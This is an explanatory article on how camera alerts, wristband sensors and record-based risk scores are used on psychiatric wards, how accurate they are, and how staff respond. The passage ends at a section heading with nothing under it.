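# Automated risk flags and machine-written care summaries in psychiatric care: how they work, how accurate they are and how clinicians act on them

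## What are staff on a psychiatric ward trying to detect, and what can they do about it?

Psychiatric wards are hospital units for people whose mental illness is currently too severe to treat safely at home. Some patients agree to come in, while others are held under a mental health law that lets the hospital detain and treat them without their consent. Patients usually have a bedroom, share a lounge and dining room, and see a psychiatrist once or twice a week. They spend most of their time around nurses and healthcare assistants, whose job includes noticing when a patient is getting worse.

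Hospitals have begun to use software for some of this monitoring. Cameras and wearable sensors record movement and vital signs, statistical models search patient records for signs of danger, and language models (AI systems that write text) summarize long records for clinicians to read before making a decision. Whether these tools help depends largely on how often harmful incidents occur on a ward and what staff can do when they expect one.

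### Self-harm, distress and unsafe rooms

Self-harm is any deliberate injury to oneself, whatever the reason. A suicide attempt is self-harm by someone who intends, at least in part, to die. Because the difference is the patient's intention, staff often cannot tell from the injury alone whether it was a suicide attempt. Some researchers use the narrower term nonsuicidal self-injury, which Elizabeth Kukielka's *An Analysis of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Among Children and Adolescents* (2020), on psychiatric hospitals and units in Pennsylvania, defines as deliberate destruction of one's own body tissue without suicidal intent. A model built from records of all self-harm predicts something different from one built from records of suicides, so a hospital should not expect either model to substitute for the other.

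Dysregulation is loss of control over emotion or behaviour, which on a ward looks like severe distress, agitation or an outburst. Clinicians treat it as a problem in its own right. In WHYY's *Inside a Philadelphia clinic's intensive approach to suicide prevention*, the clinic's director of clinical work, Lucas Zullo, describes dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches patients to tolerate distress and control dangerous behaviour, as a treatment for emotion dysregulation. Staff can see dysregulation, unlike suicidal intent, but it is a poor sign of that intent because a patient may shout and throw a chair with no thought of self-harm, and someone who means to die may seem calm.

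Environmental risk comes from outside the patient. It includes features of a room, objects in it, and circumstances, such as long unobserved periods, that make self-harm easier. Whether a room is unsafe can depend on which patient is in it.

### How often serious events happen

Serious events are rare in any one hospital. *Suicide and attempted suicide within inpatient psychiatric units* (2026) analyses 143 events that 50 facilities in Pennsylvania reported between 2016 and 2025. The researchers counted only events on the unit itself, whereas many earlier studies also included patients who had absconded or recently gone home. The Pennsylvania facilities averaged fewer than three events each over ten years, so a nurse could easily work in one of them for years without seeing an event.

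Turning a count of suicides into a rate requires the number of admissions, and published rates differ widely. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Study offers first data-driven estimate of number of suicides in U.S. hospitals* gives 3.2 suicides per 100,000 psychiatric admissions, or about one in 31,000. The review *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* cites a range of 100 to 400 per 100,000 across countries, or between one in 1,000 and one in 250. Part of the gap comes from which deaths researchers count. In *Suicide in Psychiatric Inpatients*, a study of three Austrian hospitals, only 9 of 30 in-patient suicides happened inside the hospital; the other patients died elsewhere while still formally admitted. Leaving out such deaths would cut a rate to roughly a third, which is far too little to explain a thirtyfold difference. Length of stay probably accounts for some of the rest, since patients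 who stay longer have more time at risk per admission. Incomplete reporting may also contribute.

These figures are estimates of the base rate, or how common an event is in the group and period being assessed. The base rate varies with the event and the type of unit. Self-harm is far more common than suicide. *Self-harm thoughts and behavior* cites a study in which the incidence of self-harm or suicide attempts reached 43% in units for patients involved with the justice system. It is much easier for a tool to detect self-harm on such a unit than suicide on an ordinary one.

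Most suicides by people in psychiatric care happen outside wards. The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH), in *Suicide* (2026), counted 18,602 suicides by patients between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 4,735 were in acute mental health care settings, a category wider than wards. Still, *Psychiatric in-patient care in England*, by Hunt, Baird and colleagues, describes in-patients' risk as greatly elevated, and NCISH called for a renewed focus on ward safety.

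### Watching more closely

Staff usually respond to danger by watching the patient more closely. Every patient has an observation level, which sets how often or how closely staff must look. The names and number of levels vary between hospitals, but a common arrangement has general checks about once an hour, checks every 15 to 30 minutes, and constant presence, where a member of staff keeps the patient in sight or within arm's reach. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in health care, calls this last level continuous observation. HSSIB's *Patients at risk of self-harm*, published in 2024, defines it as engaging with the patient as well as observing them, so the role involves more than standing guard.

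Local policy determines who can change a patient's observation level. Typically the nurse in charge can raise it immediately, but lowering it requires a discussion with a doctor or the wider team. The stricter rule for lowering it makes sense because a patient could die if the level is reduced by mistake. But under these rules, a false risk flag at two in the morning can put a patient under constant observation within minutes, and the patient may then have to wait until the next team meeting for it to end.

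The main drawbacks for the patient are lost privacy and sleep. Staff shine a torch into the bedroom through the night, sit by the bed, or stand at an open bathroom door. Some patients find the company reassuring, but others find it humiliating and may become more distressed, which staff could then take as a reason to keep watching.

Continuous observation is intrusive, and HSSIB's investigators, who looked at adults in general hospitals, found a lack of evidence about how to do it well or when it is the right choice. Their reference case was Emily-May, a high-risk patient who had come from a mental health hospital for surgery. She self-harmed in a high dependency unit while two members of staff were continuously observing her. Her case shows that continuous observation does not always prevent self-harm, though a single case cannot show how often it fails.

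Staff also do not always observe patients as they are supposed to. The best recent figures come from UK emergency departments. *New data finds around half of high-risk mental health patients not properly* (Nation.Cymru, 2026) reports a Royal College of Emergency Medicine audit in which departments appropriately observed 48.6% of patients at medium or high risk of self-harm or absconding in 2025, up from 29.1% in 2023. The rate dipped below 35% during a busy stretch of December. Wards have different staffing and routines, so the percentage does not apply to them, but their staff are surely under time pressure too, which is one reason hospitals find automated monitoring attractive.

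### Restrictions, and what they cost

A restriction is any limit on a patient's freedom. The mildest concern leave and belongings. In England a detained patient needs permission from the responsible clinician, usually a consultant psychiatrist, to go out, even for an hour. Voluntary patients can in principle walk out, though staff have short-term powers to hold them while arranging an assessment. A patient who is refused leave misses family visits, fresh air and practice at coping outside. Nurses usually decide which belongings to remove, and a patient can lose things that made the room bearable.

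Physical restraint means holding a patient to stop them moving freely. Whoever is present has to decide within seconds whether to use it, and it can injure or terrify the patient, particularly one who has been assaulted in the past. Seclusion means confining a patient alone in a room they cannot leave. A senior nurse or doctor normally authorises it and must keep reviewing it. Forced medication needs a prescriber and a legal basis. It may leave the patient sedated for many hours, and it can make the next conversation about treatment much harder.

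Staff in one emergency department locked a patient in a single room, with only a toilet, for more than four days, Rowe reports in *Mental health patients in crisis put at risk by 'legal grey areas'*, an article on an HSSIB investigation. They thought it unsafe to unlock the door because the patient was desperate to die and kept trying to leave, but they also called the situation cruel. Campaigners argue in EIN Presswire's *Better care means safer care for patients, staff, and the public* that ward staff still readily use restrictive practices that should be a last resort. The statement gives no figures, so it is better evidence of the campaigners' grievance than of how often staff use these practices.

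HSSIB's latest investigation, *Mental health* (2026), published on 26 November, addresses this conflict through the case of one person who self-harmed on an adult mental health ward. The investigators set out to understand how providers can support the safety of people at risk of self-harm while respecting their dignity and human rights. A nurse who lets a patient shower alone instead of ordering constant observation protects the patient's privacy but accepts some danger. Better information could ease that choice by helping staff limit intrusive measures to the patients who need them, but worse information would lead staff to use them on patients who don't and still miss some who do.

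### An alert, a score and a summary in one day

Staff on a ward receive three kinds of machine output at different times. Suppose a patient, Maya, arrived last night on a ward that uses all three.

At half past seven the night nurse hands over to the day shift. Maya's record runs to several hundred pages from earlier admissions, and nobody on the day shift has read it. They read a care summary instead, a short account of the record that software has compiled. According to the summary, she has attempted suicide before and settles when her sister visits. The summary triggers no alert and makes no prediction, but it shapes what the staff believe about Maya before they meet her. Those first beliefs matter because the danger can come early. In *Inpatient suicides in Swedish psychiatric settings*, a study of 41 in-patients who died by suicide in 2015, 22% died within 24 hours of admission.

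An omission from a summary may matter as much as an error. The Public Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds serious failings in care of young woman who died* describes a case that did not involve AI. Evie, aged 24, was a voluntary patient at a specialist hospital in London. Her records showed that drinking could increase her risk of suicide, but the risk assessment that staff were supposed to use did not include this. When staff found that she had been drinking, they treated it mainly as a breach of the rules and sent her home on short leave. She died three days later. The Ombudsman could not say that the failings caused her death.

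Lost information is a familiar problem in psychiatric care. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, reviewed 37 suicide-related claims in which the NHS had admitted liability. According to Legal 500's *Learning From Suicide Related Claims* (2026), record keeping fell short in 86% of them and handover problems contributed in 35%. These percentages do not describe ordinary care, because all the cases had already gone wrong. *Safety watchdog reviews mental health inpatient settings*, a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that HSSIB also found technology had contributed to harm where it hindered staff's access to patient information.

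At eleven the psychiatrist and the ward team discuss Maya, who wants to go out with her sister for the afternoon. The screen shows a risk score next to her name, which is a model's estimate, computed from her data, of the chance of an event within a stated period. If that period is 30 days, the score doesn't estimate the risk this afternoon, which is what the team has to judge. HSSIB has also called for services to stop using tools that sort people into low, medium or high risk of suicide or self-harm. A computed score becomes such a tool if somebody sorts the numbers into categories, for example by colouring them green, amber and red.

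At ten past two the next morning, a tablet in the nursing office sounds because a camera system has detected that Maya has been out of bed for much longer than usual. This is an alert, a flag that reaches staff in real time, and they need to respond within a minute or so. A nurse goes to check on Maya and finds her sitting on the floor, crying. They talk for a while, and the nurse raises Maya's observation level until morning.

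The nurse then writes all this in the record. The next care summary draws on that record, and the next risk score may too, so a single alert can reappear in both. A doctor who sees that the alert, summary and score agree could easily mistake them for three separate pieces of evidence.

### What it means for a flag to be accurate

A flag is any machine output that marks a patient or a room as needing attention, including an alert or a high score. Measuring the accuracy of flags requires several numbers, because they can miss patients who need attention and mark patients who don't.

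Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a flag or a clinician catches. In the Swedish study, clinicians had assessed 41% of the patients who died as being at elevated risk, so the written assessments missed more than half, though some clinicians may have worried more than they wrote down. Software could catch a larger share without being perfect.

Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system does not flag. Flagging everybody gives high sensitivity but no specificity. Even a seemingly obvious warning sign, such as a past suicide attempt, does little to distinguish patients who will die by suicide if it is about as common among patients in general. In *Inpatient suicides in Swedish psychiatric settings*, 59% of the patients who died had a past attempt, while *Self-harm thoughts and behavior* puts the share among all psychiatric in-patients at anywhere from 36% to 87%. The populations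 differ, so this comparison is rough.

A nurse who sees that a patient has been flagged also needs to know how likely the event is. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients or moments in which the event occurs. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. When an event is very rare, almost everyone assessed is a non-case, so a tool that wrongly flags only a small fraction of them will still produce more false flags than true ones, possibly many times more. A tool with the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings can therefore be useful for flagging self-harm on a high-risk unit and close to useless for flagging suicide on a general one.

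## How do cameras and wearable sensors raise an alert?

The alert that brought a nurse to Maya's room came from a vision-based patient monitoring system, which uses a bedroom camera to detect activity and vital signs. In England the system is usually Oxevision, made by Oxehealth (now called Lio). Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler found no other such system on the UK market when they wrote *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (2022), their guidance for nurse directors, and about half of England's 54 mental health trusts had Oxevision. The company's UK managing director sat on the working group that produced the guidance.

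Wearable sensors such as wristbands measure the body, and a model uses the readings to forecast distress in the next few minutes. This is much harder to get right than a camera alert, which is based on where a patient is or what the patient is doing now. Researchers have tested wristbands mostly on children and teenagers with autism.

### From the bedroom to the nursing office

An Oxevision unit is a sealed box in the patient's room with infrared lights and an infrared-sensitive camera, so it works in the dark. According to LIO's *The all-in-one platform for inpatient mental health*, machine-learning software processes the images and sends the results to portable tablets and a fixed screen in the nursing station.

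The software first relies on the room's layout to work out whether anyone is there and where they are. The *Standard Operating Procedure for the use of the Oxehealth Oxevision* (2022) from EPUT, the NHS mental health trust for Essex, warns that moving the bed can make the system less accurate. Staff there must report any such change to Oxehealth and go back to checking the room themselves until the company has recalibrated the software.

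Next, the software compares the patient's location with a set of rules, many of which involve a timer. The table below lists the main rules at EPUT, with an everyday explanation for each.

| Flag | What triggers it | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In bathroom | The patient has gone in and not come out within a few minutes | A long shower |
| No activity | The software detects no activity in an occupied room for 30 or 50 seconds, depending on the site | A very still sleeper |
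| Room entry | The software detects a second person in the room | A nurse bringing medication |
| At door | The patient stays in the doorway beyond a set time | A chat with someone in the corridor |
| Out of bed (older adult wards) | The patient leaves the bed | A trip to the toilet |

EPUT divides these flags into warnings and more urgent alerts. An alert turns the room's tile on the screen red and sounds until someone resets it. Staff can then look at a pixelated image of the room, but the trust says they must check the patient in person before resetting the alert. A later section discusses whether staff do this on busy nights.

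A nurse can also ask for a pulse and breathing reading. The system then shows a clear picture, for at most 15 seconds according to Oxehealth. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and changes its colour too slightly for the naked eye to see, but the software can detect the change in the video and count the beats, as pharmaphorum's *FDA green lights Oxehealth vital signs monitoring software* explains. It estimates the breathing rate from movements of the chest and diaphragm. Both signals are tiny, so the method fails if the patient is moving. At EPUT, a nurse who cannot get a reading from a still patient may try once more and must then go to the room.

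The tablets need charged batteries and a good Wi-Fi signal, and EPUT's list of possible faults includes slipped cameras, failed servers and unstable software updates. These faults are more dangerous than false alerts because a silent tablet looks the same whether the patients are safe or the system is down. When EPUT's staff discover a fault, they have to return to manual observations.

### What the alerts detect

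The flags in the table detect circumstances in which self-harm might be happening or might be easier, not self-harm itself. The bathroom alert is the clearest example, because the system masks the bathroom from view for privacy and the software can register only that the patient has not come back.

The no-activity alert comes closest to detecting an emergency, since a patient who has collapsed may stop moving. It doesn't identify the cause, and if the cause is self-harm, the injury has already happened. EPUT's procedure doesn't specify what counts as activity. Most people lie still for longer than 50 seconds many times a night, so the software presumably counts movements as small as breathing as activity, since it would otherwise raise false alerts throughout the night.

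A bathroom alert can therefore be accurate about the circumstance, that the patient has been in there longer than the limit, without being accurate about danger. A well-calibrated system could get the circumstance right nearly every time, but the patient will usually not be coming to harm. On an imaginary ward where 18 patients each take one shower a day that exceeds the limit, the showers alone would set off more than 6,500 alerts a year, all of them correct about the circumstance. Suicide attempts on a ward are too rare to account for more than a tiny fraction of the ward's alerts, and even self-harm of all kinds would have to be very common to account for a large share.

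The choice of patients makes this worse. EPUT allows staff to use Oxevision in bedrooms only for patients on its two lower observation levels, and never to replace a nurse for a patient who needs one at all times. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the patients whom staff consider most likely to harm themselves already have somebody with them. The camera monitors patients at lower risk, so a smaller share of its alerts will matter. But these patients spend long periods alone, and clinicians do misjudge who is in danger, so an alert may be the only warning staff get.

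### What the medical-device status covers

Hospitals and suppliers often describe Oxevision as a medical device. Cumbria, Northumberland, Tyne and Wear NHS Foundation Trust, for instance, tells patients this and says that it lets staff know where patients are in their rooms. A patient could easily conclude that a regulator has checked that the location alerts work.

Oxehealth's *Oxevision is a tool that helps staff care for patients more safely* states that the Vital Signs software is a class IIa device in the UK and Europe, the second lowest of four risk classes under European rules. Its intended use is limited to spot measurements (single readings on request) of pulse rates from 50 to 130 beats a minute and breathing rates from 8 to 39 breaths a minute. The stated accuracy is within three beats and two breaths a minute, and pharmaphorum reports a clinical trial with those results, in which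 researchers checked the pulse readings against pulse oximeters attached to the skin.

Those ranges exclude some of the patients a nurse would worry about most. For example, the stated accuracy does not apply to someone breathing six times a minute, who needs urgent help. Oxehealth also states that the software provides no alarms for vital signs, so if a patient's breathing slows, the nurse will find out only by taking a reading or going to the room. University of Oxford's *Impact case study (REF3)*, an account of the research that led to Oxevision, gives a different impression by calling it a continuous vital-sign monitoring system.

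The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the vital-signs software in 2021, and Oxehealth announced a further clearance in May 2024. AASM's *FDA clears Oxevision sleep monitoring* describes the 2024 clearance as covering software that uses video to detect when a bed is occupied and when the patient is asleep. That clearance was a 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company can do that for a sleep monitor without any evidence about self-harm.

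The system's device status supports the claim that it can measure the pulse of a patient who is lying still. It does not show whether location alerts identify patients in danger, how many of the alerts are false, or whether wards that install the system see less self-harm. *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), a review for England's care regulator, the CQC, found that two other systems had no device registration because their uses did not require it, and could not establish the status of several more. The reviewers also cautioned that much of their evidence came from people with a particular viewpoint on the technology.

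Independent research is also limited. Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024), in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, searched for studies of surveillance on mental health wards and found 27, 12 of which they rated as low quality. Six of the 27 concerned systems like Oxevision, and two concerned wearable sensors.

### Software that recognises actions

Software could in principle learn to recognise self-harm directly from camera footage. Researchers would collect video, label what the people in it are doing, train a model on some of the clips and test it on the rest. The hardest part is obtaining the video, because real footage of psychiatric patients is very private and footage of self-harm is scarce.

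To get round the shortage, *SMART* (2024) presents a new dataset of risky actions by people with mental disorders, such as hitting windows, and a model that uses both the person's movement and the surrounding scene. The model reached 94.9% accuracy on people it had not encountered in training and 93.1% on new scenes. Testing on new people and scenes matters because a model can otherwise score well by memorising a particular room. But accuracy is the share of clips classified correctly, and a collection of clips made to contain risky actions is very different from an ordinary night on a ward. Even at 94.9% accuracy, a model that judged one clip a minute would make more than 70 mistakes per room per day.

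Hyun Ghang Jeong's team at Korea University Guro Hospital in South Korea worked with a company, Geovision, on a large-scale validation study of AI for detecting self-harm early on psychiatric wards. Medical Xpress' *AI for early detection of self-harm behavior in psychiatric wards falters* (2026) reports in its headline that the AI did not hold up in real-world conditions. This result should count for most, because a study of self-harm on psychiatric wards is a better guide to what a ward could expect than a high score on a research dataset.

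Newer software called vision-language models may do better. These models take in images and answer questions about them in words, and they do not need thousands of examples of each action. *TRACER* (2026) describes a test of nine of them on video from eight intensive-care rooms at Stanford Hospital, where 16 fixed cameras had recorded about 60,000 hours of footage of 280 patients. The models had to identify 15 basic actions in 397 one-minute clips. One person labelled the clips and a second checked them. In an audit of 20 clips, the human labels agreed 92.7% of the time.

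This footage is an improvement because it comes from a real hospital, but the clips total less than seven hours, and the researchers chose them for variety in activity, time of day and severity of illness. The sample is good for comparing models but cannot be used to estimate how many false alerts a nurse would get in a week. Intensive-care patients also spend most of their time in bed, while people on a psychiatric ward walk about and sit on the floor.

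### Radar and other room sensors

Some companies have replaced cameras with radar to make monitoring less intrusive. CQC's *Vision based monitoring systems* describes new radar systems that show staff a stick figure or a dot instead of a picture of the patient. A radar sensor sends out radio waves and measures the reflections, which change as a person moves across the room or breathes.

Radar can measure breathing very accurately. In *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward*, researchers monitored 32 adults with a radar device called the Vitalthings Guardian M10, and its readings mostly fell within about 1.2 breaths a minute of a reference device. The patients were resting on an emergency ward, typically for about 40 minutes each, which is an easier test than monitoring an agitated patient all night. In *Radar-Based Contactless Monitoring in Different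 Inpatient Nursing Care Settings*, Ritter-Herschbach, Hofstetter and colleagues (2026) investigated whether nurses could use radar to follow patients' breathing, heart rate and activity in bed. This was a feasibility study, an early test of whether a device is practical to use, and it covered general nursing care, not self-harm.

Safehinge Primera Project X is a sensor designed for psychiatric bedrooms that captures no identifiable images. Health Technology Wales' *Non-contact, room-based monitoring for people receiving inpatient mental health services* (2024) found no evidence on how well it works and little information on how it operates. A radar sensor would in any case share the main limitation of Oxevision's location alerts, because a dot that stays in one corner of a room shows even less of what the patient is doing than a blurred image does.

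### Wristbands that predict distress

Unlike room sensors, wearables offer a chance to act before an incident happens. They rely on the body's stress response. When people become agitated, their heart beats faster and they sweat more, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. These changes may start before anyone can see that something is wrong. An early warning would be especially useful for patients who cannot easily describe how they feel.

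The main test on psychiatric wards is *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues, 2023). The researchers enrolled 86 young people with autism at four American psychiatric hospitals and gave them a wristband, the Empatica E4, that records pulse, skin conductance and movement. Eight could not wear it, often because they disliked the feel of it, and eight others went home before the researchers could observe them. The remaining 70 were 5 to 19 years old. Nearly 90% were male and 90% were white, and almost half spoke very little.

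Research staff watched the patients during their normal day of lessons, meals and therapy, and used a phone app to mark when each episode of difficult behaviour began and ended. In 497 hours they recorded 6,665 episodes: 3,983 of self-injury, 2,063 of emotion dysregulation (tantrums and meltdowns) and 619 of aggression towards other people. The median episode lasted about two seconds for self-injury and ten for dysregulation. The typical patient had two episodes of self-injury, but one patient had 1,318, a third of all the self-injury episodes recorded.

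The researchers then trained models to predict every 15 seconds, from the previous one to three minutes of data, whether an episode would occur in the next one to three minutes. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random moment that precedes an episode than to a random moment that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

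Their main result was an AUROC of 0.80 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with the three-minute window. The model estimates the chance of an episode at any point in the next three minutes, so a nurse who gets an alert might have three minutes to reach the patient or only five seconds. The abstract therefore overstates the warning time when it describes this as predicting aggression three minutes before it occurs.

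That figure also came from a test in which the model had been trained on earlier parts of the same sessions. On children new to the model, logistic regression scored 0.77 overall. When the researchers predicted each behaviour separately for new children, scores ranged from 0.69 for dysregulation to 0.78 for self-injury.

A more serious problem is that the better-performing models relied on human observers, whose notes supplied the time since the child's last episode. This is a strong clue because children who have just hurt themselves or had a meltdown are likely to do so again soon. Romani, D'Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems*, point out that for new children the best AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.56 without it, which is barely better than chance. To get the higher figure, a ward would need someone to log every outburst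 as it happened, and a member of staff watching that closely may not need the wristband. Imbiriba and colleagues improved their general model by adapting it to each child, even with only the sensor data, so personal calibration may recover some of the loss.

The number of false alerts a ward can expect can't be determined from the AUROC alone, because it also depends on the score that triggers an alert. Imbiriba and colleagues left the choice of that threshold for later work with clinicians and caregivers. As a rough estimate, suppose the scores before episodes and the scores at calm moments follow bell curves of the same width, with an AUROC of 0.80. A threshold that catches 80% of the moments before episodes would also flag about 36% of the calm ones. At one prediction every 15 seconds, that is about 87 flags in a calm hour. Many would run together into one long alert, but staff would still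 be under warning for much of the day.

### What has followed

Romani and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of wearables and severe behaviour problems in people with neurodevelopmental conditions. Only five had built predictive models, and three of those used the same 20 patients. One of the three reported an AUROC of 0.98. The reviewers attribute this score mostly to errors in testing, such as putting data from the same person in both the training set and the test set, which lets a model score well by recognising individual habits it learned in training.

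The same review includes one of the few false-alarm figures from a psychiatric unit. Magdalena Romanowicz's group at the Mayo Clinic had ten children aged 7 to 10 wear a smartwatch day and night during their admission, and reported 81% accuracy with a false-positive rate of 7.2%. This result looks much better than the one calculated above, but the sample is tiny, and the reviewers count the study among those that found statistical relationships without developing a predictive model.

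Evidence on adults is even scarcer. The review includes a study by De Looff and colleagues of 36 adults, whose skin conductance rose about 20 minutes before they became aggressive. That would give a nurse ample time to help, but the researchers did not build a model to test whether the rise could predict an outburst. Heat and exercise can also raise skin conductance.

More recent work has moved away from wards. Lamb, Owens and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting behavioral escalation in students with autism using physiological and movement data*, collected data from 30 autistic students in ordinary classrooms. Their best model classified the state before an outburst with 85.2% accuracy, and they found bodily changes two to five minutes before outbursts. They ran the models on recordings afterwards, so teachers received no alerts. On wards, *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High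 Behavioral Acuity* describes a flexible way to help patients get used to the wristband, which is necessary because it can't raise an alert if they pull it off. The method was developed while working with 77 young inpatients and uses rewards and techniques from speech therapy and sensory work.

A randomised trial has tested live alerts, though with families in outpatient therapy. Romanowicz, Saliba and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Digital Augmentation of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy*, studied 50 children with behaviour problems, some of whom wore a smartwatch that alerted a parent's phone when a tantrum seemed to be coming. According to Mayo Clinic, the alerts helped parents step in within four seconds, and severe tantrums were 11 minutes shorter on average, about half as long as with standard therapy. This encouraging result suggests that an imperfect warning can still help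 when the response is quick and gentle. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads a parent to go and talk to their child. It could do more harm on a ward, where the person who receives it may be looking after a dozen other patients and may respond with a restriction.

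## How do models turn patient records into a risk score?

Software computed the risk score beside Maya's name at the eleven o'clock meeting from what staff had already typed into her record: diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier admissions and perhaps the nurses' notes. It needed no camera or wristband. Developers first had to decide what the score would estimate, which parts of the record to use and how high the score must be before anyone acts. Those decisions affect patients at least as much as the choice of algorithm does.

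### Choosing what to predict, and when

A model learns by comparing past patients who had a given outcome with those who didn't, so developers need an outcome that appears often enough in old records. Clinicians most want to prevent suicide, but even a large hospital has few cases to learn from. Many developers therefore train models to predict suicide attempts, any self-harm, or staff actions such as restraint.

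Developers also have to choose when the model makes its prediction and set the prediction window, the period afterward in which the outcome counts. Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, used a model to estimate the chance that a voluntary patient leaving a psychiatric hospital in central Denmark would return involuntarily within 180 days. They made the prediction on the day of discharge because an outpatient clinic could still act on the risk. They excluded anyone who had been an involuntary patient in the previous two years, since clinicians already knew about that danger and would soon tire of flags repeating it. That left 50,634 discharges, of which 1,672 (3.3%) were followed by an involuntary admission within the window.

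A model for use on a ward needs a much shorter prediction window. Danielsen, Fenger and colleagues (*Predicting mechanical restraint of psychiatric inpatients by applying machine learning*, 2019) predicted whether staff would restrain a patient between one hour and three days after admission. Starting the window at one hour presumably excludes patients whom staff restrained on arrival, too early for a warning to help.

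The moment of prediction also limits the model to information recorded by then. If the training data include a note written after an incident, the model can detect the incident from the note. It will then perform very well in testing but fail on the ward, where it has to make its prediction before the note is written.

### From a record to a row of numbers

Perfalk and colleagues turned each patient's record into 1,828 predictors. Of these, 694 came from structured data (codes, test results and other entries in fixed fields), and most of those summarised the last 10, 30, 180 or 365 days before discharge. A predictor might be the highest score on a violence checklist in the last month, or whether the patient had taken lithium in the last year. The predictors also included past restraint, forced medication and the suicide risk level that staff had assigned, so a score built from them partly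 reflects the clinicians' own opinion.

The other 1,134 predictors came from free text, which the researchers converted into numbers in two ways. One method counted words, giving more weight to those that were frequent in the patient's notes and uncommon in other patients' notes. The other used a small language model to represent each note as 384 numbers that capture something of its meaning. This model processed only about the first 512 words or word parts of each note, so a worry that a nurse mentioned at the end of a long note might not affect the score. The researchers then averaged the results over six months of notes, which could dilute one alarming entry among dozens of routine ones.

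Software can also translate phrases into standard medical concepts. *Identification of suicidal behavior among psychiatrically hospitalized adolescents* (Carson, Mullin and colleagues, 2019) used such software to extract 11,806 concepts from 9,415 notes about 73 teenagers. The software distinguished "suicide attempts" from "no suicide attempts". With so many concepts and so few patients, some concepts will match the outcome by coincidence, so the researchers dropped any that appeared in fewer than four patients' notes.

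Text seems most useful for predicting the near future. In the Danish restraint study, nine of the ten strongest predictors came from clinical notes. *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* (2025), a Dutch study, found that adding text helped more when the prediction window was shorter. A plausible reason is that a diagnosis may stay the same for years, while notes describe the patient's recent condition.

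After preparing the predictors, developers train the model on some patients and test it on others. Perfalk and colleagues put 85% of patients in the training set and kept all of each patient's discharges in the same set. This avoids the error that reviewers blamed for the near-perfect wristband result.

### How the weights add up

Logistic regression, the simplest common model, gives every predictor a weight and adds up the weights that apply to the patient. It adds them as log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Any total in log-odds can be converted to a probability between 0 and 100%.

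Suppose an invented model estimates the chance of self-harm in the next 30 days from two facts:

log-odds = −4 + 1.2 (if the patient has self-harmed before) + 0.8 (if the patient had a recent admission)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The −4 is the baseline for a patient with neither fact on record. Four kinds of patient are possible.

| In the record | Log-odds | Chance of self-harm |
|---|---|---|
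| Neither | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Recent admission only | −3.2 | 3.9% |
| Past self-harm only | −2.8 | 5.7% |
| Both | −2.0 | 11.9% |

Adding 1.2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 3.3, and adding 0.8 multiplies them by 2.2, so adding both multiplies them by 7.4. The same weight can therefore change the probability by different amounts for different patients. A recent admission adds about two percentage points for a patient who has never self-harmed and about six for one who has.

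During training, a program adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities match past patients' outcomes as closely as possible. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which pushes unhelpful ones towards zero and makes the model less likely to fit coincidences in the training data.

In *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues (2020) applied an even simpler method, naive Bayes, to the records of 3.7 million patients in five American health systems. They compared how common each diagnosis, drug or test result was among patients who later attempted suicide and among those who didn't. The logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies became the item's weight, and a patient's score was the sum of the weights. A diagnosis of depression and a prescription for an antidepressant often reflect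 the same illness, but naive Bayes adds both weights in full, so it counts the illness twice. Logistic regression reduces this problem by estimating all the weights together.

### Models whose weights are harder to read

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have been admitted this year and, if so, whether they are under 30. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of hundreds of these trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random part of the data. In gradient boosting, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Perfalk and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting.

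Ensembles can find combinations of predictors that a simple sum would miss, but no single number describes a predictor's effect, because past self-harm, for example, might raise the score in one branch and barely change it in another. Developers usually report how much each predictor improved the model's fit, called gain. As Perfalk and colleagues explain, gain has no direction, so a clinician who sees a drug near the top of a list ranked by gain can't tell whether taking it raised or lowered the score.

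More complex models often perform little better than simpler ones. The Danish XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.84, while a penalised logistic regression on the same patients reached 0.83. *Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers* found that a penalised regression distinguished cases from non-cases about as well as a more complex ensemble, except over the shortest periods, and that its probabilities were mostly more accurate. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) reviewed five models for adolescents in *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, and three of them were also penalised logistic regressions. If two models perform nearly equally well, a ward should prefer the one that lets staff check the reasons for a score.

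Language models are harder still to interpret. The 384 numbers that represent a note have no names such as "hopelessness", so a doctor can't tell what each one means. Researchers are nonetheless testing larger models. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, for example, uses the clinical notes of American veterans. A language model can write an explanation of its score, but even a plausible explanation may not describe how the model computed the score.

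### A large weight is not a cause

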